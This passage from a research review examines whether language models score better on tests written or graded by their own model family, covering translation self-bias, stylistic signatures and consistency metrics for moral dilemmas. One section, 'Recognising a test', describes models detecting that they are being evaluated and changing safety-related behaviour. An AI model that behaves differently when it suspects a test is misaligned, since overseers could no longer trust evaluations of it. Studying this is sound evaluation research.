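None of the six respondents did significantly better on its own family's items. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, 10 percentage points, which could have been chance. The only significant difference was that Gemini did worse on its own items, perhaps because it had proposed harder ones.

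This supports the view that wrong answer keys cause much of the self-bias in ordinary model-written tests, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect from the choice of questions. GPT-4.1 was right 82% of the time. At that accuracy, the difference between a model's scores on 60 home items and 180 other items has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so an advantage would have to reach about 11 points to be significant. In the mathematics tests of Yuan and colleagues, the choice of questions added 0.0247 to relative performance, or only about 2 points at that accuracy.

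## Self-written tests graded for quality

A translation test has no answer key, because one text can have many good translations. The generator therefore can't gain by repeating mistakes in its own key, which was the main source of self-bias in the tests of Yuan and colleagues. But if the generator also grades the translations, it has another way to favour itself. Xu and colleagues measured the effects of writing and grading separately, in a paper that also appeared as *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*.

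### Three models test one another

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts for every language direction. The prompts, which set a topic, a style and a length, came from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* by Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025). All three models translated all the texts, and each model then graded the translations of the texts it had written on a scale from 1 to 6.

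Four of the six translation directions were into English, from Bemba (a language of Zambia), Luo (Kenya and Tanzania), Aymara (the Andes) and Kurdish. The other two were from English into Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues chose languages with little training data to avoid the scoring ceiling that appears in major languages such as Chinese.

For each text, the researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 for the best translation, and then averaged each model's ranks over all the texts. They defined self-bias as follows:

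self-bias = model's mean rank on its own test − its mean rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means the model does better on its own test. The results for translation from Bemba into English illustrate this.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

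Gemini's self-bias is 1.00 − (1.52 + 1.70)/2 = −0.61. The same calculation gives −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and −0.62 for Claude. The paper's main results differ slightly, with −0.59 for Gemini. Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two. At most one of the three can be the best translator of Bemba, so a reader who saw only one of these tests would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers resampled the texts 10,000 times and found that each model's lead on its own test was much larger than chance would explain.

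The other languages gave similar results. Eleven of the twelve self-bias values for translation into English were negative. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, at 0.005.

### Peer consensus and tied ranks

The formula treats the average ranking by a model's peers as its true rank, which is doubtful when the peers favour themselves too. Suppose three models translate equally well, and each ranks itself first on its own test and splits second and third place evenly between the others. Each model then has a mean rank of 1 at home and 2.5 away, so its self-bias is −1.5. Its true rank is 2, so its own test raised it by only one place. The other half place comes from its rivals ranking themselves first on their tests, which pushed it down. The value of −1.5 correctly measures the difference between home and away results, but it overstates how far a model raised itself above its true rank.

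Two peers can also make the same mistake. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 both misinterpret the same Bemba expressions, a Claude model that interpreted them correctly would grade more accurately than its peers but look biased.

Tied grades cause a different problem. The three models' ranks add up to 6 when there are no ties, but in the Bemba results they add up to only 3.85 on Gemini's test, 4.63 on GPT-4.1's and 4.41 on Claude's. Equal grades must have shared the better rank, and Gemini must have given the most of them. This generator effect moves every model's rank on Gemini's test towards 1, and a "home vs. away" formula does not remove it. Subtracting each test's average rank before applying the formula changes the self-bias from −0.61 to −0.39 for Gemini, from −0.20 to −0.36 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.67 for Claude.

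The average over the three models is −0.47 with or without this correction, because each test counts once as home and twice as away. This average compares all home scores with all away scores, as Blanquart and colleagues recommend. The averages in these results are therefore more trustworthy than the values for individual models.

### Separating writing from grading

To isolate the effect of writing, Xu and colleagues replaced the grader with MetricX, a program that Google trained to estimate the quality of a translation. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of 200 texts per direction from FLORES-200, a standard collection that people wrote. These are the results for translation into English:

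| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test, MetricX graded | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 | −0.152 |
| Wrote and graded the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 | −0.368 |
| Graded only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 | −0.349 |

(Another table in the paper gives Gemini's value for writing as −0.17, which would change the average to −0.167.)

Writing the test therefore improved a model's rank by about 0.15, even with an outside grader. Google makes both MetricX and Gemini, but a constant bias toward Gemini's translations would raise its ranks on all three tests and cancel out when the tests are compared. This row of the table is the most relevant to forced-choice value studies, which have no judge. Studies that let respondents answer freely and use a judge from the generator's family are closer to the second row.

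Xu and colleagues describe the effects of writing and grading as additive, and argue that combining them amplifies the bias. Their figures support this for Claude, whose bias when it did both is larger than the sum of its two separate biases. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias when they did both than when they only graded. The comparison isn't exact, because the models graded different texts when they only graded. MetricX also gives finer scores than a six-point scale, so it probably produced fewer ties. The table is good evidence that both effects exist, but it doesn't show how they combine.

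Self-preference may also explain less of the grading effect than it seems to. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may favour its own answer because it got the question wrong, and would have favoured the same mistake from any model. They estimate that allowing for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. This could easily happen in translation, where a model that misreads an Aymara word will probably misread it again while grading and then mark down the models that understood it.

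### Repetitive text as an explanation

Xu and colleagues first considered a simple explanation for why a model translates its own texts better. Their prompt asked for a source text together with a reference translation, so a model might have avoided sentences it couldn't translate. When they asked for the source text alone, MetricX scores got worse, most of all for Gemini, but self-bias did not shrink. With each model both writing and grading, average self-bias went from −0.47 to −0.51 for Bemba and from −0.36 to −0.37 for Aymara.

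They therefore propose that the cause is poor command of the source language. A model that writes Aymara badly relies on a small stock of words and sentence patterns, which differs from model to model. It handles its own stock phrases better than other models do, and as a judge it scores the results higher. A model that writes a language well uses a wider range of phrases, so its texts don't favour it.

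The researchers tested this by measuring how many short sequences of characters the texts had in common, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each text with the five most similar texts from each model. In Aymara, texts scored 40.3 on average against other texts by the same model and 34.6 against texts by different models, a gap of 5.7. The gap was 3.9 in Bemba, but only 1.3 and 1.6 in the two sets of English texts.

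Vocabulary showed a similar pattern when measured by type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. In the low-resource languages, the average ratios of any two models were between 0.66 and 1.49 standard deviations apart. In English, they were at most 0.19 standard deviations apart. This fits the explanation, but the ratio measures variety rather than style, and two writers with equally varied vocabularies can still favour very different words and subjects.

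In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini got stuck repeating one phrase, then translated the text into a normal English sentence that ended with "various other activities". Among 400 texts in Bemba and Aymara, 89 of Gemini's contained this kind of repetition, compared with 23 of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

Xu and colleagues found that Gemini was better than the other models at repairing its own broken texts, but this can explain only a small part of its self-bias. Their percentages correspond to 12 repaired texts out of 89 for Gemini, 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. Even if every repair moved Gemini up by two places, 12 texts out of 400 would change its mean rank by only 0.06. GPT-4.1 had no clear advantage in repairing its own loops. Claude wrote no loops, yet it had the largest average self-bias when it both wrote and graded.

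Narrow vocabulary and repeated phrasing are more plausible causes than outright loops. Selecting more varied texts reduced self-bias or left it about the same, which gives the explanation some causal support but leaves room for other causes.

### English source texts

Most value studies use dilemmas in English, which all the leading models write well. If the explanation is right, these dilemmas should give their generators little advantage of this kind. The results for translation from English support this. With MetricX as the grader, the self-bias from writing was 0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude, an average of about zero. When the generators also graded, the average was 0.03 for translation into Bemba and zero for Aymara.

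However, reversing the direction changed the language of the translations as well as the source texts, so the graders had to assess Bemba and Aymara. If they do this badly, their rankings will be noisier and a real advantage will look smaller than it is. An experiment that kept the output language fixed would be more convincing.

Two studies of newer models help somewhat because they changed who wrote the test but not its languages. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests models on the medical records of invented patients. It had a GPT model rewrite the free text in 100 patients' records while keeping the facts and all the correct answers the same. The ranking of the four models tested stayed essentially the same. GPT 5.3, the one related to the new writer, gained no advantage from the familiar style. All four models became worse at finding information in the rewritten records, and GPT 5.3 declined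 the most.

The other study, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), points the opposite way. A model wrote pairs of conversations and planted one flaw in one conversation of each pair. Respondents had to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh when it no longer wrote the test, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third when it wrote the test.

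These results are compatible if wording matters less than content. In *Synthetic Hospital*, only the wording changed. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the generator also determined how each flaw would appear, so a respondent that applies the same standards for evasiveness and disorganisation would match the answer key more often. Value dilemmas fall between these cases because their generator usually determines the content but sets no correct answer.

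### Open-ended prompts in English

Xu and colleagues also tested their result outside translation. Each model wrote open-ended requests like those people send to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. All three models answered each request, and the model that wrote it graded the answers. This task is closer than translation to a value study with free answers, because the prompts and answers are in the same language and people could reasonably disagree about which answer is best.

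The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, citing averages of 0.025 for Gemini and −0.017 for Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.205 in English and −0.208 in Korean. Those values are almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. GPT-4.1 writes English far better than Bemba, so poor command of the language can't explain the similarity.

The same generator effect as in the Bemba translations likely explains this. All three models ranked better on GPT-4.1's English test than on the other two, probably because GPT-4.1 gave more equal grades. The next table shows the published values before and after subtracting this effect.

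| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, published | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 | −0.073 |
| English, corrected | −0.058 | −0.060 | −0.100 | −0.073 |
| Korean, published | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 | −0.059 |
| Korean, corrected | −0.025 | −0.096 | −0.056 | −0.059 |
| Bemba, published | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 | −0.261 |
| Bemba, corrected | −0.385 | −0.091 | −0.308 | −0.261 |

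After the correction, GPT-4.1 is no longer an outlier in English, and all three models seem to have a small advantage on their own tests. Their average advantage in English is less than a third of the average in Bemba, so command of the language still appears to matter a lot.

This small advantage could reflect a modest effect of writing in English or no effect at all. It may be partly chance, since resampling the texts in the Bemba translation test moved some mean ranks by about 0.1, although the similar average in Korean makes chance less likely. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with an outside grader, so the advantage may also come entirely from grading. But if the models gave top grades to most English answers, the ties would hide part of a real advantage.

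There is slight evidence of an effect on dilemmas too. For *RoleConflictBench*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write a set of conflicts between social roles, and scored how closely models' choices followed the urgency of each situation. They report no self-preference, but the two models' scores show a double difference of about 6 points in favour of home items.

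### How far three models can take the argument

The main experiments of Xu and colleagues included only one model per family, so they don't show whether a relative of the generator would gain as much. One of their additional experiments provides some incidental evidence. In it, the three large models ranked translations by three downloadable models, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. For Bemba, Gemma's mean rank was 1.125 on Gemini's test, 1.110 on GPT-4.1's and 1.160 on Claude's, so it gained almost nothing from Gemini's test. However, Gemma was already close to the best possible rank, so there was little room for an advantage to show.

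Gemma ranked first, Mistral second and Qwen3 third on all three tests. The gaps between neighbouring models were at least 0.47 of a rank, larger than most of the biases in the study. Pombal and colleagues found similar reliability on a larger scale when they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and grade an English test for up to 22 models. The test's ranking matched human votes on Chatbot Arena for about 86% of model pairs.

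The effect is very likely real for these three models, because the results are consistent across four low-resource languages. It is harder to tell whether it holds for models in general, because the sample includes only three families. The English results are too small and too mixed to support a general estimate.

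## How a dilemma can match its author's concepts, phrasing and priorities

A respondent could benefit from a related generator's dilemmas even if they have no answer key. The generator may build the story from concepts that related models apply in the same way, phrase it in a style they read more easily, or give the most detail to the harms they also weigh most heavily. A respondent may also recognise the text as its own family's work, or as a test, and answer differently as a result.

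Researchers now have strong evidence that model families leave recognisable marks in their text. A home-field advantage also requires those marks to affect a model's choices, and to affect them more in the family that wrote the dilemma than in other models. Far fewer studies have looked for such effects.

The examples below show these channels one at a time. In them, two invented generators, A and B, rewrite parts of the care-home dilemma, in which a resident asks an AI assistant not to tell her daughter about a fall.

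### Concepts

> **Generator A:** The resident has not agreed to let you tell her daughter about her fall. Do you hide it?  
> **Generator B:** The daughter has trusted you for two years to tell her how her mother is. Do you hide the fall?

A's version of the story is about consent, and B's is about loyalty. Suppose the developer of A's model family trained its models to treat consent almost as a rule. A model from that family can settle A's version by applying the rule, and will probably give the same answer every time. The rule helps less with B's version, so the model's answers to it may vary more.

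Model families tend to write about different things. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models from four families short openings without a topic, such as "Actually,", and let them continue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, and GPT-OSS in less than 0.05%. Kwon and Zou left out the chat format that normally narrows a model's output, so generators working from seeds probably differ less. A family does not reliably do best on the topics it writes about most. GPT-OSS wrote about law least often of the four families, but it does not necessarily do worse on law tests.

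Shared concepts can give a model an advantage only if related models sort situations into values more similarly than unrelated models do. The evidence for that is weak. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus, from three different companies, to tag the choices in a set of moral dilemmas, and people had to settle only about forty disagreements. But the models chose the tags from two short lists, and they would probably have agreed less if they had named the values freely.

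*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared how models represent 66 values internally. The researchers measured how similar every pair of values was in each model's internal activity and correlated these patterns between models. Among models with the same type of training, the correlations were 0.87 to 0.93 within the Olmo and Qwen families and 0.82 to 0.90 between them, so belonging to the same family made only a small difference. Family might matter more for commercial models, because companies train theirs towards different lists of values, whereas the researchers trained both families in the same way.

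Even if two model families both tag an option as Care, they could act on Care in different situations. Liu and colleagues found that the similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted how training a model on one would affect its behaviour on the other (a rank correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measures of internal activity). A list of values derived from one family, like the Claude-derived list behind the dilemmas of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, could carry over that family's distinctions.

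A researcher could test whether shared concepts cause A's lead over B by having A's generator write stories from B's seeds and values, and B's generator write stories from A's. If the lead is the same whichever family supplied the seeds and values, shared concepts are not the cause.

### Phrasing

> **Generator A:** The resident fell this morning. She says she is unhurt. She asks you not to tell her daughter. Do you hide the fall?
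>
> **Generator B:** This morning the resident fell – she says she is unhurt – and she asks you not to tell her daughter, and now you must decide: do you hide the fall?

Both versions give the same facts in the same order and differ only in style. The strongest current models can identify such styles reliably. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They asked other models to name the company behind each text, without giving them a list of companies. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 99.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%.

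In their explanations, the models associated GPT with hedged claims, Claude with charity towards opposing views, and Gemini with intensifiers and dramatic adjectives. Some of these traits affect more than wording. A model that treats both sides charitably will probably write more balanced dilemmas than one that relies on dramatic adjectives.

Rewording removes only part of a family's signature. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers from eight models, each from a different family. It identified the right model 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. After a language model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifier was still right 56% of the time. On the original answers, the signature was clearest when models had the most freedom, and in one test accuracy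 was 95% for arguments and advice but only 36% for rewrites of existing text. A generator that invents a whole story from two words should therefore leave a much clearer signature than one that fills in a researcher's template.

All this shows only that signatures exist. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found one way they might matter to a reader. Five open models read their own and one another's answers, and each was most certain about the next word when reading its own text. For models with about 70 billion parameters, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of uncertainty), roughly equivalent to having 10% to 33% fewer equally likely words to choose from. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference also appeared when the text was in the user's turn, where a respondent would read a dilemma. However, a model that is more certain about the next word of a dilemma may not be more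 certain about how to answer it. The experiment also compared each model's own text only with text from other families, so it does not show whether text from another model in the same family has the same effect.

Studies of models' choices have found little sign of an advantage from authorship. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used these choices to compare how often models chose their own descriptions and how often they chose other models', adjusting for the appeal of each model's writing and how much each chooser favoured model-written text. Models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4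 chose each other's text slightly less often than expected.

All five models did favour GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. In a value study, a shared preference like this would be a generator effect and would not favour any model family. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing between two texts is a different task from choosing between two actions in one text. Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the question, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

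*The Quine Test* (2026) is a little closer to value research, because it measures how well written descriptions reproduce a model's choices. When both were written from the same 90 recorded choices with the same prompt, models' descriptions of themselves scored 0.781 and other models' descriptions of them scored 0.771, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had first seemed much larger, at 0.904 to 0.771, but in that comparison the self-descriptions came from introspection, while the other models had worked from the recorded choices.

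Some evidence points the other way, including the small phrasing effect Yuan and colleagues measured on questions with right answers. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models explained mathematics problems to other models. Telling the explainer which model it was helping tended to raise accuracy more when the two were the same model or came from the same family. The researchers suggest that models may understand explanations from their own family better, but the explainer may also have been better at adapting its help to a model from its own family.

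Rewording a prompt usually changes the answers only slightly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had GPT-4.1 reword 30 open-ended prompts and compared answers from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.781 between answers to different wordings and 0.821 between repeated answers to the same wording. Because GPT-4.1 did all the rewording, the comparison could not show whether GPT models reacted differently from the others. Two answers to the care-home dilemma can also have very similar wording but end in opposite choices.

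Familiar wording may not help in general. According to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), most reworded prompts that worked well were no closer than the originals to the nearest text in a large web collection. This evidence is only indirect, because that collection differs from a model family's own output.

Researchers can test the effect of phrasing by having another model family reword family A's dilemmas. If A's lead over family B stays the same, phrasing probably contributes little. Because a paraphrase can keep much of what identifies the original author, researchers should also confirm that a classifier can no longer identify that author.

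### Priorities

> **Generator A:** She has walked in the garden every morning since her husband died, and she fears her daughter will make her stop. She could fall again.
>
> **Generator B:** She could fall again, break her hip and lie on the floor until somebody finds her. She would like to keep walking in the garden.

Both versions mention the walks and the risk of another fall. Version A describes the loss of freedom in detail and the injury only briefly, while version B does the opposite. A generator that ranks freedom above safety might well write version A, and a respondent with the same ranking would find hiding the fall clearly better.

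A's version will probably push almost any respondent towards hiding the fall. This creates a home-field advantage only if it pushes A's relatives harder than other models. Suppose A's model and B's model both hide the fall 60% of the time when the two harms get equal detail. Each has a 52% chance of giving the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.4²). If A's version raises the rate to 90% for A's model and 70% for B's, those chances become 82% and 58%, and A's model looks much more consistent. If the rate rises to 90% for both, the dilemma has become easier without giving A's model an advantage.

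No known study has tested whether a generator's choice of detail affects related respondents more than unrelated ones, but there is some evidence on whether related models share priorities. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a moral test that uses images as well as text, found very high correlations between the results of models from the same family. However, the best closed models, from OpenAI and Google, also formed their own cluster. Choi and colleagues found that models were best at identifying their own family, even when given only its answers to moral or political questions. Models from other families relied more on stated preferences to identify Claude than to identify other models. This suggests that some families have distinctive priorities, or at least distinctive ways of stating them.

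Research on errors suggests that strong models have a lot in common, whatever their family. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Being from the same company added only 2 percentage points. In a collection of 349 models, it added nearly 7, and sharing a basic architecture added nearly 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they came from different companies.

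The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task with more room for reasonable disagreement. The effect of a shared company was small enough that it could have been chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Llama models gave slightly more similar creative answers than unrelated models did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

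If strong models also share most of their priorities, the details A chooses will help B's model nearly as much as A's own. But shared factual errors may be weak evidence of shared values, because models from different companies learn many of the same facts from the same public text, while each company decides which values to train for.

The best evidence that matching content can matter comes from an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), which Żatuchin also reanalysed. Four models answered questions after reading two passages, one retrieved from existing text and one written by a model. The tendency to follow the model-written passage averaged 0.595 when the answering model had written it, 0.555 when another model from its family had, and 0.393 when a model from the other family had. Żatuchin points out that a passage written by a model usually repeats what that model would have answered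 anyway, so the answering model may have followed the passage because of its content. In the product experiment, by contrast, the human and model texts described the same facts, and no clear advantage appeared.

This fits the idea that shared beliefs matter more than shared style, and a generator's priorities could enter a dilemma in the same way. The support is limited because the experiment covered only two families of old models, and the difference between same-family and other-family models could be chance. A more direct test would be to rewrite the dilemmas so that both harms get equal detail. If A's home advantage stays the same, the generator's choice of detail does not cause it.

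### Recognising the author

It was long unclear whether models could recognise their own text at all. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right just over 10% of the time, no better than guessing, and for longer texts they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of cases. Desai and colleagues got much better results a year later, partly because their models were stronger and partly because naming a company is easier than naming an exact model. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, but recognising the family would be enough for a home-field advantage.

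Some models still often get the family wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for only 59% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. If it mistakes other companies' dilemmas for OpenAI's, recognition could affect its away scores as well as its home scores. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and noted the same dry wit. This is consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs. Either model might therefore have some home-field advantage on Claude-written dilemmas.

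Recognition doesn't require anything like a sense of self. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes models' guesses about who wrote a piece of code to surface style. A model that can identify an author when asked may not do so while answering a dilemma. G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B could report whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer, but seemed to make the necessary comparison only when it was about to report. Its greater certainty about its own text came from a different internal process. Newer models may work differently, but this result is a good reason not to treat success on a recognition test as evidence of favouritism.

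A researcher can test for favouritism by telling respondents that another company wrote the dilemma, without changing its text. If their choices stay the same whichever company the researcher names, knowing the author probably has little effect.

### Recognising a test

> **Generator A:** You are the assistant model in a care home. A resident asks you not to tell her daughter about a fall. Do you hide it? Answer "Action 1" or "Action 2".
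>
> **Generator B:** 07:40, resident fell in room, says unhurt. 08:15, physiotherapy moved to Thursday. 08:30, resident asks you not to tell her daughter about the fall. Please write today's report for the daughter.

A's version looks like a test, and B's looks more like ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for suspecting a test into three types: artificial details, a benchmark they remember, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. A tidy dilemma with two labelled actions could easily prompt the third, whoever wrote it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models probably don't yet do some high-stakes tasks in practice, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the writing.

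Studies disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of being tested and found that their safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

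No known study compares how often models notice tests written by their own family with how often they notice tests written by others. An apparent advantage could also arise by coincidence, for instance if A's dilemmas look more like tests than B's and A's model reacts more strongly to any test.

Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) rates this suspicion on a seven-point scale, on which any explicit mention of being tested, however tentative, scores at least 4. Similar ratings on home and away items would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Asking the model directly whether it is reading a test may itself prompt the suspicion.

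### Cues that favour one option

Details unrelated to a dilemma's values can also push respondents towards one option. The word "hide" makes silence sound worse than "keep private" would, and some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. These cues matter for home-field advantage only if they affect model families differently.

The product experiment shows that a cue such as option order can affect home and away items differently. The order of the options determined 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. As a result, Llama seemed to choose its own text about 20 percentage points less often than other models' text. Mixtral seemed to favour its own text by 12 points. When Żatuchin counted only the choices that stayed the same in both orders, Llama favoured its own text by about 2 points and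 Mixtral by almost nothing.

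## What it would mean to look consistent, principled or aligned at home

A generator that matches a respondent's concepts or priorities changes how strongly each dilemma draws that respondent towards one action. Whether this makes the respondent look better depends on what the study measures. A consistent model makes the same choice when the wording, option order or setting changes. A principled model makes choices that a single ordering of values predicts. An aligned model chooses what a specification or reference answer recommends, or avoids options that the study counts as risky. A model can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a model that hides the resident's fall in every version of the care-home dilemma is consistent, but it will get a poor alignment score if the study treats hiding as deception.

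### Consistent

The simplest measure of consistency is how often a model picks the same action after a change that shouldn't matter. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, put 1,730 model-written dilemmas to 20 models in four forms. The models were asked either to choose between two actions or to say whether the first was better than the second, and each question was asked with the actions in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same action in both orders of the first question 96.1% of the time, but in all four forms only 82.7% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 94.8% and 68.7%. A home-field advantage could therefore raise consistency only slightly in a study that just swaps the options, but by much more in one that also changes the question.

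Raw agreement has a weakness, because a model that nearly always picks Action 1 will agree with itself whatever the dilemma is about. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers taken at random from the whole collection differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose a respondent answers ten dilemmas twice and gives different answers to two of them, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. If half of its 20 answers are Action 1 and half are Action 2, the expected disagreement is 0.53 and alpha is 0.62. If 18 of the 20 are Action 1, the expected disagreement is 0.19 and alpha is −0.06, even though raw agreement is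 80% in both cases.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues use alpha to check whether a model's priorities stay consistent across five common settings in their dilemmas. Different settings involve different stories, so they have to compare the model's priorities rather than its answers to the same question. If each setting gives one ranking of the values, alpha is close to the average rank correlation between settings.

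A toy model shows how a home item could raise these scores. Let u be the dilemma's pull on the respondent, positive if it favours Action 1 and negative if it favours Action 2. The respondent chooses Action 1 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

and two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Pull (u) | Chance of Action 1 | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
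| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

At a pull of 0.5, the respondent agrees with itself only slightly more than half the time. At 1.5, it agrees with itself 70% of the time and seems to have firmer values, although only the dilemma has changed. The model also covers respondents that always give the same answer to the same prompt. If each rewording shifts the pull by a random amount with a standard logistic distribution, the chance that such a respondent chooses Action 1 is still p.

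Alpha doesn't solve the problem. In a large set where half the dilemmas pull towards Action 1 and half towards Action 2, all with equal strength, alpha is (2p − 1)², which rises from 0.06 at a pull of 0.5 to 0.40 at 1.5. Alpha does correct for one-sidedness, since it would be zero if every dilemma pulled equally hard towards Action 1.

The effect of a home item's extra pull on agreement depends on the other features of the dilemma. An extra pull of 0.5 adds 0.03 to agreement when the respondent starts from a tie, 0.09 when the pull is already 1, and 0.01 when it is already 4. Two studies could therefore report very different advantages from the same underlying match.

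Real models behave much like the toy model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 established dilemmas. It estimated each model's leaning from numerical ratings of the two actions, then asked yes/no questions in different forms. Replacing "approve" with "oppose", or printing "no" before "yes", made little difference where a model leaned strongly and a large difference where it was nearly undecided. In the toy model, if one form adds 1 to the pull and another subtracts 1, the rates of choosing Action 1 differ by 44 percentage points when the pull is 0.5, but by only 10 points when it is 3.

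A steady score can therefore come from a robust model or from easy dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in Huang's main analysis, yet the form of the question had almost no effect on its average. Gemini 3 Flash also had small average effects in some formats, but it was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. According to Huang's fitted curves, it had two large, opposing biases, and its strong leanings hid much of their effect.

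### Principled

A model could answer every dilemma the same way each time and still follow no general order of values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for such an order in 23 models by measuring how often their preferences formed cycles and how well a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, predicted their choices. Larger models had fewer cycles and more predictable choices, which is a respondent effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested fitted rankings on held-out choices. Across seven models and four subjects, the rankings predicted 94.4% of these choices on average.

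Those studies asked models to compare outcomes directly. Models often rank values less consistently when the values conflict inside a story. *The Staircase of Ethics* found cycles among Schwartz's values in nearly all the models it tested on moral dilemmas, and attributed them to contextual cues. The model that writes a dilemma chooses many of those cues, so it could affect how principled the model answering it looks.

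A respondent can look more principled at home simply because the dilemmas there are easier for it, meaning that each one pulls it more strongly towards one answer. Suppose a respondent ranks Privacy above Truthfulness and Truthfulness above Care, and answers one dilemma for each of the three pairs. If every dilemma pulls it towards the higher value with strength u, and it chooses that value with probability p, its three answers form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). This probability is 24% at a pull of 0.5, 15% at 1.5 and 5% at 3, although the ranking is the same throughout. Asking each question many times and using the majority answer removes most of these accidental cycles.

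Strict tests of order are also sensitive to pull. Wasson and colleagues used a lenient standard, which requires a model to follow the order at least half the time in every comparison, and a strict one, which requires at least 90%. In the toy model, meeting the strict standard takes a pull of about 2.2, so even a respondent with a perfectly stable ranking would fail it on any dilemma with a weaker pull.

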